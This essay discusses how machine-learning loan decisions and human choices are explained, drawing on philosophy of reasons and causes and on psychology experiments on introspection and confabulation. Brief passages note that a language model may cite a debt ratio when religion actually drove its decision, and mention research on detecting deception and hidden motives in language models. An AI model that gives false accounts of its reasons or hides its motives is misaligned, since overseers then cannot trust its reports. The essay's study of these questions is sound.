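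Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that experts who know a simple model's limits can use it to answer many "what if" questions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) goes further, arguing that approximations can yield scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the results by experiment. A biologist can check in the laboratory a factor that a method picks out, but a borrower who has been refused a loan can't run a comparable test.

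### What people ask for when they ask why

Mittelstadt and colleagues report that an earlier check of a reading list on explainable AI found no paper that used social-science research on explanation. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed that research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). He concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. For example, the philosopher Peter Lipton asked his three-year-old why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said he was full. Being full might explain why the boy didn't eat the food, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it instead of leaving it on the plate.

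Suppose the woman's neighbour has the same high debts but has always paid on time. The network gives him 0.40 and approves him. If she asks why it refused her and not him, the answer is her late payments. Lipton requires such an answer to cite a cause that was present in one case with nothing corresponding to it in the other. High debts were also a cause of her refusal, but the neighbour has them too. Her Shapley values would rank debts (0.45) above late payments (0.25), which is also correct but doesn't answer why the network refused her and not him.

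Contrastive questions can be easier to answer than open ones. As *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, one needs to know only the difference between the two cases and not every cause of the event. Software can also search for a contrast. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed finding an altered application c with this formula:

argmin over c, max over λ of [ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x) ]

Here x is the woman's application, c is the altered one, f(c) is the network's output for c, and T is the output she wants, such as a refusal probability of 0.50. The distance d(c, x) measures how far the altered application is from hers. As λ grows, so does the penalty for missing T, so the search has to reach T while changing the application as little as possible. The result is true of the network itself, since no simpler model stands in for it. But someone has to choose d, which determines whether paying off $2,000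 is a smaller change than a year of prompt payments. Páez sees no principled way to make that choice.

The choice of contrast can also hide grounds for objecting to a decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives an explanation could choose one that discourages people from contesting the decision. Räz doubts that all explanations are contrastive, and points out that comparing two applications means taking the model for granted. The woman may have a better complaint about the bank's choice of model than about anything in her file.

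Miller also found that explanations are selected. People rarely expect a complete cause, and they pick one or two causes from many, with some bias. Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. If the bank tells the woman that it refuses 70 per cent of people on her income, she will still want to know why. Explanations are also social, because people adapt them to what they think the listener already believes. A loan officer can skip what the applicant knows and respond when she looks puzzled, but a printed list of scores is the same whoever reads it.

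### Reasons and causes

None of the accounts so far requires the bank's model to have had a reason for refusing, just as a steel ball needs no reason to roll towards a magnet. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may say that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. Her answer gives a cause, but not a reason for knocking over the cup.

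If the loan officer says "her debts are too high", he gives a reason for rejecting her, which answers the question "Why?" in Anscombe's sense. If he says "I was tired", he probably gives only a cause. If he says "I didn't realise I had clicked Reject", he denies that the question applies, because he did not know he was rejecting her. "No particular reason" still counts as an answer. Anscombe also thought people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves.

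Several philosophers of the time concluded that reasons are not causes, and that a reason makes sense of an action by showing what the person saw in it. Donald Davidson argued against them in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Suppose the officer wants the bank to avoid losses and believes that the woman's debts make her a bad risk, but also dislikes people of her religion. Either would make sense of the refusal, and he might sincerely believe what he does about her debts yet refuse her purely out of dislike. Having a reason therefore differs from acting on it, and Davidson argued that the best account of the difference is that the reason one acts on causes the action.

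Davidson thought that where there is a cause there is some law, but that it might be a physical law that doesn't refer to beliefs or wishes, so he wasn't committed to a law about loan officers. The reason must also cause the action in the right way. In a later essay, Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about how to specify the right way for a reason to cause an action.

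Davidson's argument applies to the language model that rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. The debt ratio it cited would make sense of the rejection, but that doesn't show that the ratio caused the decisions to differ. In this pair it did not, because the ratio was the same in both applications.

### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

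The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached beliefs and desires through prediction, describing three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance relies on what its parts are for, as when someone uses a diagram to predict how a chainsaw will work. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory trace the electrons in its circuits, but it is far quicker to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win.

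Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. They are short, and people can test them by predicting further decisions from them. If a council bans tall buildings, for example, it is enough to know that the councillors wanted to protect local amenities and believed the ban was necessary, and nobody asks for scans of their brains. Zerilli adds that, without a special reason, it makes little sense to ask more of machines that do human jobs.

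For a network that scores loan applications, the equivalent of beliefs would be the facts in the file and the generalisations it learned in training, such as that people with high debts tend to default. The equivalent of a desire would be trivial, just to give each applicant a score. Zerilli claims only that something in a network can play the same part as beliefs in predicting what it does, not that networks literally have beliefs. He gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" is short, predicts the classifier's mistakes, and shows at once that its decision was unjustified.

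Zerilli allows that some cases need a deeper explanation. The short explanation may predict badly, the system may be malfunctioning, or the system may rely on a correlation that nobody can account for. In that last case, knowing the system's "belief" doesn't help anyone judge the decision.

A more serious difficulty, which Rudin raised about COMPAS, is that an explanation can predict well and still cite the wrong factor. If a model uses age and criminal history but not race, Zerilli says, an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading, but valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. Davidson's argument suggests a harsher verdict, since the model did not act on race. In the loan experiment, an explanation could instead omit a factor that mattered. Religion changed few decisions, so an explanation that cites only debts might predict nearly all of them and still be wrong about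 the applicants whose religion mattered. Rerunning their applications with only the sentence about religion changed would reveal the error.

### What a model would need in order to have reasons

Dennett's condition is the easiest for a model to meet. On his account, a model has beliefs and desires if treating it as an agent that has them predicts its behaviour well over a wide range of cases, whatever its inner structure. The bank's network might qualify in a thin sense. Language models' behaviour is much richer but less stable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Researchers who test language models for deception can't assume that the models have no hidden motives, as Zerilli could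 when discussing a simple classifier.

Davidson's argument adds a causal condition. The model would need something like a belief that the woman is a bad risk and an aim of avoiding bad risks, and these would have to cause the refusal in the right way. Suppressing the features for unaffordable debts could provide evidence about causation, but it wouldn't show that those features amount to a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Davidson, like Dennett, thought that having beliefs and desires depends on whether they make rational sense of one's behaviour, including what one says, so no single feature could be a belief on its own.

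Anscombe's question is the hardest to satisfy. The model would have to know that it was refusing the woman, and know this without inferring it from evidence as an onlooker would. A scoring network can't respond to the question at all. A language model can write "because her debts are too high", but a stranger who had read the file and the decision could write the same sentence, so writing it doesn't show that the model has this knowledge.

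## How accurately do people explain their own choices?

Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision to find out whether the applicant's debts caused it. Psychologists get around this problem by introducing something that affects what people choose, asking them why they chose as they did, and checking whether their answers mention it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one of several small experiments described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, and most seemed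 to find the question strange.

Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They weren't sure what caused it. Perhaps shoppers usually look at everything before choosing, and these shoppers looked from left to right.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered prompts such as "Name a detergent". Memorising "ocean" with "moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorisation doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

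People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect.

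Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They had limited success, because most of the influences they expected to affect people had no effect, while many they had expected to be irrelevant did affect them. They also accepted that some shoppers might have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that their results didn't show people could never be accurate.

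### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people who explain a choice are usually applying a general theory about what influences such choices. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider with the same theory should give much the same explanation.

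Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about someone applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in five ways, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each woman rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such factors would influence their own ratings.

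The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
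| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, at 0.98. Good academic results are widely seen as a sign of intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects, and the outsiders made similar mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows she is aware of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows just the general situation. This is a good standard, whatever one thinks of their results, because it separates privileged access from common knowledge.

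Under Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people can still be right quite often about their reasons. People should be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and when few other influences seem plausible. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, for example, the victim knows why he dislikes the stranger. Earlier studies had found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different kinds of information. Nisbett and Wilson thought these professionals might just be remembering the rules they had learned in training. A loan officer who cites the debt ratio could also be right because he remembers a rule from training.

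### What one shopper could know

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that effects on a group can't show what one person is able to know. Suppose 21 of the 52 shoppers took the right-hand stockings. If position had made no difference, about 13 would have taken them. Position would account for about eight of the 21 choices, and the other 13 shoppers might have been right to deny its influence. Since almost everyone denied it, some must have been wrong, but the totals don't show which ones.

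The comparison with outsiders has a similar weakness. Suppose the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant less and another like her more, by the same amount, so that the average effect was zero. An outsider who guessed that coffee made no difference would match the average but miss both women's reactions, which each woman might have reported exactly. Nisbett and Bellows couldn't check this, because each woman read only one file. Each correlation in their table also rests on only five points, one for each factor, so the low figures are very imprecise.

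Smith and Miller reanalysed this experiment's data and found evidence that the readers did have some access to what had influenced them. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Nisbett and Wilson had agreed that people know about their mental contents, such as sensations, plans and whatever they are attending to, and had contrasted these with processes. But it is hard to say where contents end and processes begin. According to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, the experimental debate soon stalled, and the psychologist Peter White had concluded by the late 1980s that the original proposal was untestable as it stood.

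Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. That may be right. Suppose a shopper says that the weave of the right-hand pair looked finer, and it did look finer to her because she came to it last. Her answer would then be an accurate reason-giving explanation, since she counted the weave in that pair's favour. It would fail only as a full causal explanation, because it leaves out the position that made the weave look finer.

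### Reasons for a choice nobody made

To show that a particular person was wrong, researchers needed to know what that person had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do this. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one to the participant, who picked it up and, on some rounds, explained the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, it was the photograph the participant had rejected.

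The researchers analysed 354 of these swaps, from 118 people. Participants noticed only 46 (13 per cent) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, told participants about the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Even when they counted people who also picked out some unswapped photographs, the total noticed was no more than 26 per cent. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

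Some participants gave reasons that fit only the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. Many remarks, such as those about a nice face, suited either woman. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations for swapped and unswapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

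When Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. This time the researchers used computer analyses of the wording to compare 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 ordinary ones, and again found very few differences. One participant, explaining the supposed choice of a woman they had rejected, said she looked very kind and reminded them of a good friend.

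In the 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues considered the radical possibility that people make up their ordinary explanations too, since they explain choices they never made in just the same way as choices they did make. The experiment doesn't establish this, because someone who remembers a reason and someone who invents one may use the same words. The participants were also holding a photograph as they spoke, so some may have been describing what they saw. The similarity does show that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a false one. The speakers also misjudged themselves, as 84 per cent of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

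### Did they really fail to notice?

People may notice a swap and keep quiet. Contradicting an experimenter is awkward, and someone with no reason to suspect a trick might assume that she had pointed at the wrong picture. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that the interviews had ruled out that participants were just afraid to say something odd was going on.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people noticed that their choice had been swapped, even if they didn't say so. They measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when something surprises them. The two experiments, one with colour photographs and the other with faces, involved 64 people in total. Participants chose pictures on a computer, so the swaps didn't require sleight of hand. In eight of the 30 rounds, the wrong picture appeared for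 five seconds before participants had to explain their choice. After the experiment, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify which pictures had been swapped.

Grassi and colleagues found that participants often noticed swaps without reporting them. Their pupils also widened more after swaps than on ordinary rounds, whether or not they said anything. The researchers concluded that people are less blind to their own choices than the earlier experiments had suggested.

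This is a serious problem for any estimate of how common choice blindness is, but it doesn't show that everyone who kept quiet knew about the swap. A person's pupils might react to an unexpected picture even if she never consciously realised it was the wrong one, and someone who has just been told about the trick may persuade herself that she noticed it. People in this experiment also had more time to study the pictures than people who had to start talking as soon as they picked up a photograph. And keeping quiet about a swap they had noticed doesn't explain why some of Johansson's participants praised features that their chosen face did not have, unless they were deliberately playing along.

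People may miss swaps only because they don't expect anything to go wrong. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested whether a warning helps. Eyewitnesses identified someone in a line-up, and the researchers later presented a different member of the line-up as the person the witness had picked. Warning the witnesses about possible mistakes helped them detect the swap sooner, but did not increase the proportion who detected it.

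Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) tried to measure what people still knew about their choice while accepting false feedback about it. They used a brain–computer interface to track participants' decisions as they made them, and sometimes told participants that they had chosen the other option. Participants who accepted this still had some internal trace of their real decision, but the feedback had more influence on what they reported. They misreported their decision mainly when the internal evidence for it had been weak and variable, and they were more confident in these mistaken reports than in their correct ones.

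These results suggest that a person's account of a choice combines internal evidence with whatever outside information is available. Someone who had a strong preference should be harder to fool than someone who could have gone either way. The loan officer's explanation is presumably more reliable for an application he refused at once than for a borderline one, though he may sound equally sure about both.

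### The shovel and the chicken shed

Psychologists call it confabulation when someone makes up a false account of his own reasons without realising it. The best-known example comes from a patient whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. To treat his severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of his brain. After this operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one half.

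Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech and his right hand. They showed a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. They then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set. His right hand picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel, which is used for clearing snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

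The experimenters knew why his left hand had picked the shovel, but the speaking half of his brain lacked that information. It did have information about the shovel and the claw, and it produced an explanation that fitted both, which he gave without saying he was guessing. Gazzaniga took this as evidence that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes sense of what a person does.

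The case shows how easily someone who does not know the real reason for his choice can produce a plausible false one. Surgery had removed the usual way this patient might have learned about the snow, so the case cannot be used to estimate how often people with intact brains are unaware of their real reasons.

### A verdict without reasons

People sometimes admit that they can't give a reason for a judgment. In a study circulated in 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told about thirty students a story about a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said that this was wrong, and the interviewer challenged each reason they gave. When students mentioned the risk of a disabled child, he pointed out the contraception, and when they said that the siblings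 would suffer emotionally, he replied that they hadn't. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

Haidt concluded that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If the risk of having a disabled child had caused the student's verdict, he might have expected the verdict to change once the student accepted that there was no risk. But removing a reason after someone has reached a verdict is a different test from removing it beforehand, because a reason may help produce a verdict that then persists without it. People often keep a first impression, for example, after learning that it was based on a mistake.

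A simpler objection comes from Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), who found that many people don't believe the siblings' decision would turn out to be harmless, despite what the story says. Someone who thinks Julie and Mark are likely to suffer still has a reason for her judgment, even if she has stopped arguing with the interviewer. When McHugh and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews, some people did admit to having no reasons, but such admissions were a minority of responses and their rate varied from story to story.

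So dumbfounding probably does happen, though less often than the original study might suggest. It is also rather different from the shovel case, because a student who says she can't explain why she thinks something is wrong is accurately reporting how little she knows about her own judgment.

### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought psychologists had been asking people the wrong question. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone adding two numbers on paper can say each step as she does it. If she is thinking in images, she first has to put them into words, which takes longer but needn't change how she solves the problem. But if an experimenter asks why she started with the units, she may have to look for an answer that was never part of her thinking.

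People can also report their thoughts soon after a short task, while they still remember them. The longer they wait, the more they have to reconstruct. On this view, shoppers couldn't report the effect of position because they had never attended to it as a reason and so had no memory of it.

An experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss shows how a report can be accurate and still leave out the cause. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he questioned them persistently. One of them, a psychology professor, said that he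 had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have imagined them, but that doesn't explain why the image came to him just after the cord moved.

Talking might change how people think. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

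The result for thinking aloud is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the reports are complete. Someone can solve a puzzle equally well while talking and still fail to mention what gave her the idea. The result for explaining suggests that having to explain a decision may change how people make it. If a bank required its officers to justify each decision as they made it, they might decide more carefully, and their explanations might be accurate, but only for decisions made under that requirement.

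### The weights people say they use

Many ordinary choices involve comparing several features, such as the size, location and kitchen of a flat. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much each feature mattered to them. They measured each person's choices separately, which deals with Smith and Miller's objection.

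In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each option a total value:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Here each a is the option's score on one of nine features, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose one home scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and another scores 0.5 and 1.0. A renter with weights of 0.75 for size, 0.20 for the kitchen and zero for everything else values the first home at 0.715 and the second at 0.575, so she takes the first. A renter with the two weights reversed would value them at 0.33 and 0.85 and take the second. Researchers can estimate a person's weights from a large number of their choices.

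Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between imaginary homes, or between real films, and then state how much weight they thought they had given each feature. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 in one experiment on homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes seemed to use only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

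The participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features. People may add up weighted scores, or they may take a shortcut by choosing on a single feature, treating all the features they care about as equally important, or just noting which option is better on each one. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants correctly reported which of these shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

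The researchers then applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They showed each outsider all of one participant's choices and paid the outsider according to how accurately they estimated that participant's weights. The outsiders' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants did better, at 0.80 and 0.57, although they weren't paid for accuracy, and they were also more accurate about their shortcuts. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that even a well-informed outsider does not.

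The result surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the experiments on homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

However, the experiment made self-knowledge fairly easy. Participants saw each flat's nine scores in a table, which people choosing a flat don't usually have, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

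Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, reports a less encouraging result. When 471 people named the feature they considered most important, only 12.9 per cent named the one that seemed to matter most in their choices. Guessing among the nine features would give about 11 per cent. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that it takes many choices to estimate accurately how much weight someone gives each feature. The estimates may therefore have been wrong for some participants who described themselves accurately.

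These newer results are consistent with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people were deliberately comparing, whereas the shoppers failed to report something that nobody would compare on purpose. A renter could say exactly how much weight she gives to size and location and still not know that she favours whichever home she sees last.

### How an experimenter can tell

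People explain some parts of a decision more accurately than others. They are most accurate about what they were paying attention to, if they report it soon afterwards, and about how much the features they knowingly compared mattered to them. They are much less accurate about the effects of things they did not think of as reasons, such as the order of the options or a word they had recently memorised. They also struggle to say what they would have done if one of these things had been different, which a causal explanation requires.

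Suppose the bank wanted to know how far to trust its loan officers' explanations. It could give each officer a few hundred invented applications with different incomes, debts and payment histories, in random order throughout the day. It could estimate from the officer's decisions how much weight he gave each entry and whether he rejected more applications after lunch. It could then ask both the officer and a colleague who had seen the same applications and decisions how the officer had decided.

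The officer would probably describe how much weight he gives debt and income more accurately than his colleague could. If he did, this would be evidence that he knew more than an outsider could learn from the bank's lending policy and the record of his decisions. There is much less reason to expect him to do better on the effect of the time of day. His colleague might even describe that effect more accurately, if she noticed a run of refusals at one o'clock that he blamed on weak applications.

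Even if the officer did better than his colleague on debts and income, the bank would not know how. He might have direct access to his own decision-making, or he might remember years of earlier refusals that his colleague had never seen. Morris and colleagues could not completely rule out an explanation like the second for their own results, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than others.

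## How do people know what they think?

When the loan officer says he refused the woman because he judged her a bad risk, he doesn't first look up his own record. A colleague would need evidence like that to find out what the officer thought, but the officer seems able to say it without checking. Philosophers disagree about how he does this, and their theories have different implications for how far the woman should trust his answer.

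According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge of the world, and that people get some of it by a method they can use only on themselves. Few philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their own mental states. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him because she trusts him, so she is wrong about her own mind.

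### An internal monitor

John Locke wrote in 1689 that the mind's awareness of its own workings is so like perception that it might be called "internal sense". Modern inner-sense theories describe a mechanism that takes a mental state as its input and produces a representation of that state. In some versions, the mechanism reuses the original state's content. If the officer believes that this applicant will probably default, the mechanism copies that content into a second belief, "I believe that this applicant will probably default". Because the mechanism copies the content instead of inferring it from his behaviour, the second belief will normally be true as long as the mechanism works properly. He doesn't need to know how it works, just as he doesn't need to know optics to see.

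This would explain why self-knowledge is usually quick and accurate, and it requires only that one part of the brain register what another part is doing. It would also explain why his colleague can't know his thoughts in the same way, since her monitor is connected only to her own brain. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted that this limit depends only on how the monitor is connected, so in principle one person's monitor could scan someone else's mind.

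Sydney Shoemaker objected that if self-knowledge depended on a monitor, a perfectly rational person could lack one, as a rational person can lack sight. Such a person would be "self-blind". She might see that it was snowing, but not know that she believed it until she noticed herself putting on boots. Until then, she could sincerely say, "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is." Shoemaker thought that no rational person with ordinary concepts could be in this position. Amy Kind replied that even if he is right, this shows only that rational people will know their own minds, which they might still do using a monitor.

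A monitor would be less help to the officer in explaining why he refused the woman. It could detect his belief that she was a bad risk and his decision to refuse her, but detecting both states is different from detecting that one caused the other. An inner-sense theorist can therefore accept Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. The shoppers may have known which pair they preferred without knowing that its position had made them prefer it. Wilson later limited the original conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that "the conscious self" causes them.

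### Interpreting oneself like anyone else

Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that people understand their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to understand other people's, and that they have no monitor for their beliefs and decisions. This faculty, which psychologists call mindreading, interprets what the senses provide. For example, if an applicant sighs and pushes her papers away, the officer takes her to be discouraged. He has more evidence about his own thoughts, such as the sentences he says in his head, his mental images and his feelings, but he still has to interpret it.

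On this theory, the officer hears himself think "43 per cent, no chance" and interprets this as a judgment that the woman is a bad risk. He will usually be right, because the ideas behind his inner speech are already active in his mind when he interprets it. In the same way, someone who has just been talking about money hears "bank" as a place that lends it.

The officer doesn't notice that he is interpreting. Carruthers thinks this is because the mindreading faculty has a built-in shortcut, which is to treat anyone who thinks he is in a certain mental state as being in that state. When the faculty applies this shortcut to the officer's own mind, it keeps him from wondering whether he has misread his thoughts.

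Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some students believe they have little choice, while others sign a form saying that they freely agree. Afterwards, only the second group reports weaker opposition, or even support, although their essays are no better argued than those of the first group. But if the experimenter first asks them how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before.

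According to Carruthers, the students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful. They imagine possible answers and choose one that makes them feel better. Then they hear themselves give this answer and take it to be what they believe. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

Dominic Murphy, who is largely on Carruthers's side, replied that the students may have actually changed their minds. They would then be wrong about why they support the increase but right that they support it. Carruthers answered that nobody has described a mechanism by which a question could replace one belief with another. The change does seem to happen only when someone asks, since students who can relieve the bad feeling in another way keep their old opinion. But people often change their minds for poor reasons, and being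 asked for an opinion could well prompt them to do so. The experiments show that people's reports of their beliefs are easy to influence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them, but they don't show whether the beliefs change too.

Jordi Fernández raised a different problem. He knows he believes that there are no clowns on Jupiter, though he has never done anything that he could interpret as a sign of this belief. Carruthers conceded that people can answer such a question without first interpreting themselves. On his account, a person searches his memory for whether there are clowns on Jupiter and answers, "I believe there aren't". He knows that he believes it only once he has said this, aloud or silently, and understood what he said. Fernández's other example is harder to explain this way. He knows that he has no belief about whether the number of stars is even, but his memory supplies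 no answer for him to put into words, unless "no idea" counts as one.

Georges Rey doubted that inner speech and images give people enough evidence to work out what they think. In his example, he is lying awake at night with an itch, an advertising jingle and pictures of Paris going through his head when he remembers a trivial encounter with a neighbour. He is confident that he resents the neighbour, but he couldn't have worked this out from such a jumble. Rey suggested that mental states carry internal tags, like the file extensions that mark one computer file as a document and another as a photograph. Carruthers replied that people can hear hope or fear in a friend's voice on the telephone, from the voice alone. But the friend is trying to make herself understood, and Rey's jingle and itch aren't attempts to communicate. Rey admitted that he knew of no studies of how accurate people are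 about their thoughts in such moments.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues does not settle this dispute. People described their own choices better than observers who had seen every choice, but Carruthers allows people evidence that observers lack. A renter might have thought "too small" each time she rejected a flat, and her observer could not have heard it. To separate the two theories, researchers would have to give observers access to the person's inner speech and feelings as well, which nobody knows how to do.

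### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans suggested in 1982 that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the world rather than about themselves. Evans said that when he is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to consider the same things as when he is asked whether there will be one. He thinks about armies and alliances. Similarly, if the woman asks the officer whether he believes she is a bad risk, he looks at her debts.

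Philosophers call this "transparency", and they mean almost the reverse of what machine-learning researchers mean by it. A person looks through a belief at the world, as through a window, without examining the belief itself. Machine-learning researchers call a model transparent when people can see its mechanism. The officer can answer Evans's question without learning anything about how his mind works, just as a bank that looked only at the applicant's debts would learn nothing about how its network had used them.

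It isn't obvious why this method should give the officer knowledge of himself, since her debts are one thing and his opinion another. Alex Byrne's answer is that people follow a simple rule of inference:

p, therefore I believe that p

For example, the officer goes from "she will probably default" to "I believe that she will probably default". Nobody reasons from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows this rule ends up with a true belief about himself, even if the premise is false. The rule works only in the first person, so the officer can't safely infer from the same premise that his colleague believes the woman will default.

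Matthew Boyle objects that the inference would look unreasonable to the person making it. Many people the officer has no opinion about will default, so the fact that someone will default is no evidence of what he believes. Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that considering the question may create a new belief. If the officer reopens the file a week later and finds the missed payments, he may sincerely say that he thinks she is a bad risk, but he will have learned nothing about what he thought at one o'clock a week earlier.

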